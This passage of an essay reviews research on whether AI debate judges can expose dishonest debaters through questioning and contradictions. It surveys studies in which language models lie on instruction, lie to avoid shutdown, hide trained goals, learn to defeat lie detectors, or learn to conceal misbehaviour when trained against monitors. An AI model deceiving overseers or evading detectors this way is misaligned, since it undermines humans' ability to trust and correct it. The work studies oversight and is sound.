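### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments isolates the effect of exposing an inconsistency. Khan and colleagues came closest by varying whether judges could ask questions, but a question may not expose a contradiction, and they did not report accuracy separately for debates in which one was exposed. Elasky's comparison of openings with full debates measures the effect of an opponent's first objection. Rahman's and Carro's results are for whole debates.

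Researchers could test this directly by showing judges the same debate with and without a conflicting answer from a copy of one debater. Berman did something similar with filmed trials, changing only the witness's consistency. The test would need to include conflicting answers from copies of debaters who were right as well as those who were wrong, to see whether judges turned against both.

Researchers would also need to know how often copies contradict debaters who are wrong and how often they contradict debaters who are right. Suppose a copy contradicts 40% of debaters who are wrong and 30% of those who are right. If a debater is equally likely to be right or wrong, a contradiction raises the probability that the debater is wrong from 50% to only 57%. If copies contradict 5% of the debaters who are right instead of 30%, the probability rises to 89%. None of these experiments measured either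 rate.

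## Which findings carry over from suspects to AI debaters

A judge who catches an AI debater in an inconsistency might reason the way a detective does:

1. Questioning exposed an inconsistency in this debater's answers.
2. Liars are more inconsistent than truth tellers.
3. So this debater is probably the dishonest one.

No study has tested this whole inference on AI debaters, and existing measurements of language models cover only parts of it, so applying it to debaters relies on analogy. The second premise is doubtful even for people. Liars and truth tellers barely differ in how consistent they are from one interview to the next (g = 0.05), and they differ widely only when the questioner has independent evidence (g = 1.38). Whether either result applies to language models depends on what causes it in people.

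The conclusion also doesn't fully address a debate judge's question of which answer is right. Developers assign each debater a side, and a debater with the wrong answer may believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* points out that such a debater could argue as effectively as its opponent. For the judge's purposes, whether a debater is honest depends on whether it argues for the right answer, whatever it believes.

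### Honest models also change their answers

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently even when neither has a reason to lie. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tries to distinguish this random variation from deception by defining deception as strategic inconsistency. In its example, a deceptive model correctly names Intel as the developer of a product, then switches to AMD when the question hints at AMD. A model with a mistaken belief would be wrong both times, and a guessing model would vary without any pattern.

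The distinction is hard to apply to real answers. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models questions neutrally and then again under pressure, and treated conflicting answers as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the doubtful cases came from tests in which a user expressed an opinion. Hearing the opinion sometimes changed the model's answer at random, in either direction, but the original labels counted every change towards the user's view as deception. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that contradictory answers in different contexts are not necessarily evidence of a lie.

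A judge can reduce this problem by measuring how much the model's answers vary when it has nothing to gain. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) kept a question only if a model gave the same answer in ten out of ten neutral attempts, then added a misleading hint to see whether the answer changed. A debate judge could similarly put the disputed question to ten copies of the model that have no side to defend. Ten matching answers don't completely rule out random variation, since a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will still give that answer all ten times in about a third of such tests.

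### Memory, rehearsal and mental effort

Honest people change their stories because they reconstruct an event each time they remember it. A debater can reread the transcript, so a week's delay would not make it forget what it said. The nearest equivalent to a surprise second interview is to question a copy of the debater without the transcript, which has to work out its answer afresh. Honest copies should mostly agree if the answer is in a document they can read, but otherwise they may guess, and their guesses will differ. Judges therefore have to ask questions that an honest debater can answer, as interviewers do when they ask suspects unanticipated questions.

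Human liars stay consistent largely by rehearsing. Language models vary widely in how well they keep up a lie without any special preparation. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) tested this on several now-outdated models. The models were told to deceive, either by the user or in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. After each lie, they were asked a follow-up question.

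| Model | Source of the instruction | Lies in the first answer | Lies continued consistently in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | User | 244 of 583 | 173 (71%) |
| o1 | System prompt | 383 of 543 | 263 (69%) |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 309 of 583 | 198 (64%) |
| o1-preview | User | 178 of 571 | 50 (28%) |
| Gemini | User | 544 of 580 | 23 (4%) |

A single follow-up question disrupted nearly all of Gemini's lies but only about a third of GPT-4o's. A judge who had concluded from Gemini's lies that AI liars falter under questioning would have trusted GPT-4o too much.

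Training could make debaters more consistent than any of these models. If judges reject debaters who contradict themselves, training on the judges' verdicts will reward consistency whether or not the debater is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that using a monitor as a training signal could lead an AI system to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

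*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training a model against a lie detector reduced deception only when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, the training kept the model close to its original behaviour, and the answers used for training were not ones the model had just produced itself. A judge who notices only occasional contradictions would not meet the first condition, so training against that judge might mainly teach debaters to avoid getting caught.

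Copies of a model may agree on a falsehood even when they can't confer, because they have had the same training. Two human partners have to arrange their story beforehand, but two copies could both have learned to give the same plausible figure whenever they don't know the real one. A judge can sometimes use this shared habit to detect a false answer. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, had models choose an object from a short list and answer yes-or-no questions about it. They then duplicated the conversation and asked each copy about a different object on the list. One copy should have said yes, so if every copy said no, at least one answer was false.

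None of the three models denied every object in the 300 games each played without a shutdown threat, so the true rate of honest slips was probably no more than about 1%. When the models were told that losing would lead to shutdown, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. Each denial looks reasonable within its own conversation, so the lie can be detected only by comparing conversations. But a model that had learned to say yes to one particular false option would pass this test.

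The idea of overloading a liar transfers poorly. The closest equivalent would be limiting how much a debater can compute before answering, for example by denying it time to reason. That might stop a dishonest debater from checking a new answer against its earlier ones, but it could also cause honest debaters to make mistakes. Mental load has not reliably separated human liars from truth tellers, and there is no clear reason to expect it to work better on machines. A good protocol also doesn't need to overload the liar. In the theory by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

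### Evidence the debater has not seen

Strategic use of evidence has the best chance of carrying over, because it relies on the speaker not knowing what evidence the questioner has, and an AI can lack that knowledge as easily as a person. In the debate about the kidney disease drug, suppose the judge has a verified quotation stating that the trial admitted only patients with mild disease. Before revealing it, the judge asks the debater defending the drug how ill the patients were. If the debater answers that many had severe disease, its answer conflicts with the quotation, and it can no longer claim that it was talking only about mild cases.

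However, debaters usually know more than the judge and may guess what evidence the judge has. A debater that has read the whole trial report can assume the judge might quote any part of it. It can then describe the patients accurately and argue that the result applies to sicker people anyway. The withheld quotation would still be useful, because the debater would have to defend a weaker claim.

A judge can avoid this problem by creating the evidence after the debater has answered. If the debate is about whether a program works, the judge can ask each debater for a rule that predicts the program's output, then run the program on a randomly chosen input, so that neither debater can prepare for the test. Many disputes about history, law or policy can't be tested this way.

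### When people question two AI systems

One recent experiment comes close to the situation of a judge who questions two debaters. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective game with two copies of GPT-4.1. One copy was allowed to lie about a fictional offence, and the other was told to tell the truth. Players could ask each copy up to four questions, and neither copy saw the other's answers. Both copies had been told that the one judged guilty would be shut off.

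Players identified the liar in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, which is better than chance but close to the 54% that people achieve with human speakers. Those who used all eight questions did no better than average. In about 65% of games, players asked both copies much the same questions, but this was not significantly related to accuracy. Players who accused a copy directly were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, and players may have accused copies mainly in games they already found confusing.

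The deceptive copy hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and it asked the player questions roughly three times as often. A statistical model using these and two other features of style identified the liar in 75.6% of games. As with the human suspects who said "I don't remember", evasion was a better sign of lying than most players realised.

These results show little about withholding evidence, because the players had none to withhold. Both copies knew the facts in the case file, so a player who asked about a timestamp had no independent record to compare with the answer. The stylistic cues may also be specific to GPT-4.1 or to the instructions it received, since Candussio and colleagues trained and tested their statistical model on games with the same three stories.

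*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) gives another reason to distrust stylistic cues. Its detector caught 89% of deceptive texts when different models had written the honest and deceptive ones, but only 2% when the same model had written both, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote a text. *RogueAI* avoids this error because both players' suspects were the same model, but a judge whose experience comes from debates between different models might make it.

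### Lie detectors for language models

Researchers have also built automatic lie detectors, some of which rely on asking the model further questions. An early example comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), by Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues. After a suspected lie, they ask the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions. A classifier then uses the pattern of how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" to predict whether it lied. The classifier doesn't check whether the answers are true or whether they contradict the suspected lie.

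In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this method and a newer one that asks the model directly whether it lied and uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it answers. Both methods worked well on models that had simply been told to lie. On models trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers was much lower. It fell from 85% to 50%, the same as guessing, for the unrelated questions and from 81% to 65% for the direct question.

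Training explains only part of this drop. When Cooney and colleagues instructed a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, while the direct question was 85% accurate. The unrelated questions therefore seem to fail on this type of lie however it arises. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning was 82% accurate on the trained liars, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

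Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results from probes trained on about 153,000 transcripts. They tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney's group. They measured *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. The AUC was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the models and 63% for the worst. Cooney's direct question had reached an AUC of 75%, although the two sets of tests were not identical.

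In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, so no judge could have told them apart by reading the denials. The probe distinguished them with an AUC of 99.5%. A judge who relies on text therefore needs to ask another question that the two models would answer differently, or to get evidence from outside the conversation.

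Outputs can also become less informative as a model lies more confidently. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, told Gemma-2-9b to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly. One detector used only the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. Its AUC was 0.99 when the model seemed unsure of its false answer and 0.68 when it seemed most confident. The AUC of a detector that read the model's internal activity stayed near 0.95. This result is for one model, but a person who reads only the chosen answer has even less information than the weaker detector.

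Internal detectors also have weaknesses. After Dingeto trained a model to defeat the detector, the detector's reading of the hidden answers fell to the level for questions the model couldn't answer. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), none of six detectors caught half of the lies in a benchmark when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest answers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that adding a follow-up question improved detection for Llama models on some datasets but made it worse for Qwen models.

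Debate poses a problem for these detectors because a debater is playing a part. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on models that had adopted personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers but not to users of a free service. Their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users. A debater that argues for an assigned answer could likewise show few internal signs of lying, although these experiments didn't test one.

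### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that honest debaters contradict themselves in 20% of debates and dishonest ones in 30%. If a judge questions a debater who is equally likely to be honest or dishonest and finds a self-contradiction, the probability that the debater is dishonest is 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. Now suppose that honest debaters contradict verified evidence in 10% of debates and dishonest ones in 60%. If the judge finds this kind of contradiction instead, the probability is 60/(60 + 10), or about 86%.

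A debate judge can question both sides, and exactly one of them is dishonest. If only one debater contradicts itself, the other's consistency is further evidence that the inconsistent one is dishonest. If the debaters contradict themselves independently of each other, the dishonest debater is the only one to do so in 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of debates, and the honest debater is the only one in 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%. The probability that the inconsistent debater is dishonest is therefore 24/38, or 63%. If both contradict themselves, the evidence cancels out and the probability that either one is the dishonest debater returns to 50%.

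The evidence may also be wrong. Incorrect evidence is likely to favour the wrong answer, so the last column of the table assumes that it reverses the rates: the honest debater contradicts it in 60% of debates and the dishonest one in 10%. The column also assumes that the evidence is wrong in one debate in five.

| What the judge finds | Self-contradiction | Clash with correct evidence | Clash, evidence wrong one time in five |
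|---|---|---|---|
| One debater questioned, and it slips | 60% | 86% | 71% |
| Both questioned, only one slips | 63% | 93% | 76% |
| Both questioned, both slip | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy over all debates | 55% | 75% | 65% |

The first three rows give the probability that a debater who slips is dishonest. The last row assumes that the judge questions both debaters, rejects the one who slips if only one does, and guesses otherwise. Self-contradictions raise accuracy only five percentage points above guessing, because in 62% of debates both debaters or neither contradict themselves, and the judge has to guess. Clashes with evidence remain more useful than self-contradictions even when a fifth of the evidence is wrong.

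### Advantages a detective does not have

A judge can restart an interview with an AI debater as often as necessary. Human suspects become more careful once an interviewer reveals some evidence, but a fresh copy of a debater has no access to what the judge has shown another copy. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a form of cross-examination in which a debater questions an earlier version of its opponent, for instance the one from two moves before. This lets the debater question its opponent as it was before an objection came up.

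Asking many questions can also make a weak cue more reliable. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) mentions that people can avoid some of a model's bad behaviour by questioning it to check its consistency and comparing several answers to the same query. Suppose an honest debater's copies contradict it on 20% of questions and a dishonest debater's copies on 30%. After 100 independent questions to each side, the judge can expect about 20 contradictions from the honest debater's copies and 30 from the dishonest debater's. The standard deviation of the difference is about 6, so the dishonest debater will have more contradictions about 95% of the time.

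That calculation is too optimistic for most debates. It assumes that every honest debater has the lower rate of contradiction, whatever the topic, and that each answer gives new information. If an honest debater has misread a table, its copies may all repeat the mistake, or they may contradict each other about it. Asking 100 copies measures this debater's rate of contradiction precisely, but doesn't show whether dishonesty caused the contradictions.

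The judge also has help from the debater's opponent, which may know enough to ask questions the judge wouldn't think of. The players in *RogueAI* had no such help. But the opponent's goal is to win, and a dishonest opponent can use ambiguous questions to make an honest debater seem to contradict itself. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues also showed that real AI critics miss many errors.

Questioning copies of a debater and repeating questions make inconsistencies easier to expose, but they don't make an inconsistency a reliable sign of a wrong answer. Training may remove the obvious contradictions first, leaving the judge with consistent debaters on both sides. Checking claims against something outside the debaters is less vulnerable to this problem, because a debater can't learn to make a false claim match an accurate test that it can't predict.

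### Rules for a judge

The argument supports five rules, each inferred from research on people and partial evidence on models. None has been tested as an instruction to judges who question AI debaters.

1. *Get commitments before revealing evidence.* This depends on the debater not knowing what the judge can check. The judge should ask about several matters, so that the questions don't give the evidence away, and close off likely excuses before disclosing it. Where possible, the judge should choose the test after the debater has committed itself.

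2. *Check the disputed fact.* A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but not which one, and the evidence may be wrong too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person should accept a model's claim only if it passes checks that each have a known limit on the chance of passing a false claim. That limit has to hold whatever was said earlier, because the model's answers can steer the person towards easier questions.

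3. *Separate contradictions from omissions.* Honest people drop and add details, and honest copies of a model may do the same. A judge should ask whether both statements could be true before counting them as inconsistent. If they couldn't, the judge should find out how often copies with no side to defend give conflicting answers to that question, and whether the opponent's copies do as badly.

4. *Note evasion.* A debater can avoid contradicting itself by hedging, changing the subject or answering with a question. This counts against it only if an honest debater would know the answer, so the judge should put the same question to the other side. "The report doesn't say" is a good answer when the report doesn't say.

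5. *Tell judges in advance what to look for.* Observers of human interviews were right 75.8% of the time when they knew which cues to use and 52.4% when they didn't. Judges of AI debates also need protection from irrelevant cues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rewrote one side of AI debates about detective stories to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated early impressions. Among 369 human judges, this shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. The instructions must also name a good cue, since Masip's readers did worse when they counted every consistent answer (65%) than when they used their own judgement (76%). For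 AI debates, the best candidate is a clash with a fact that the judge has checked.
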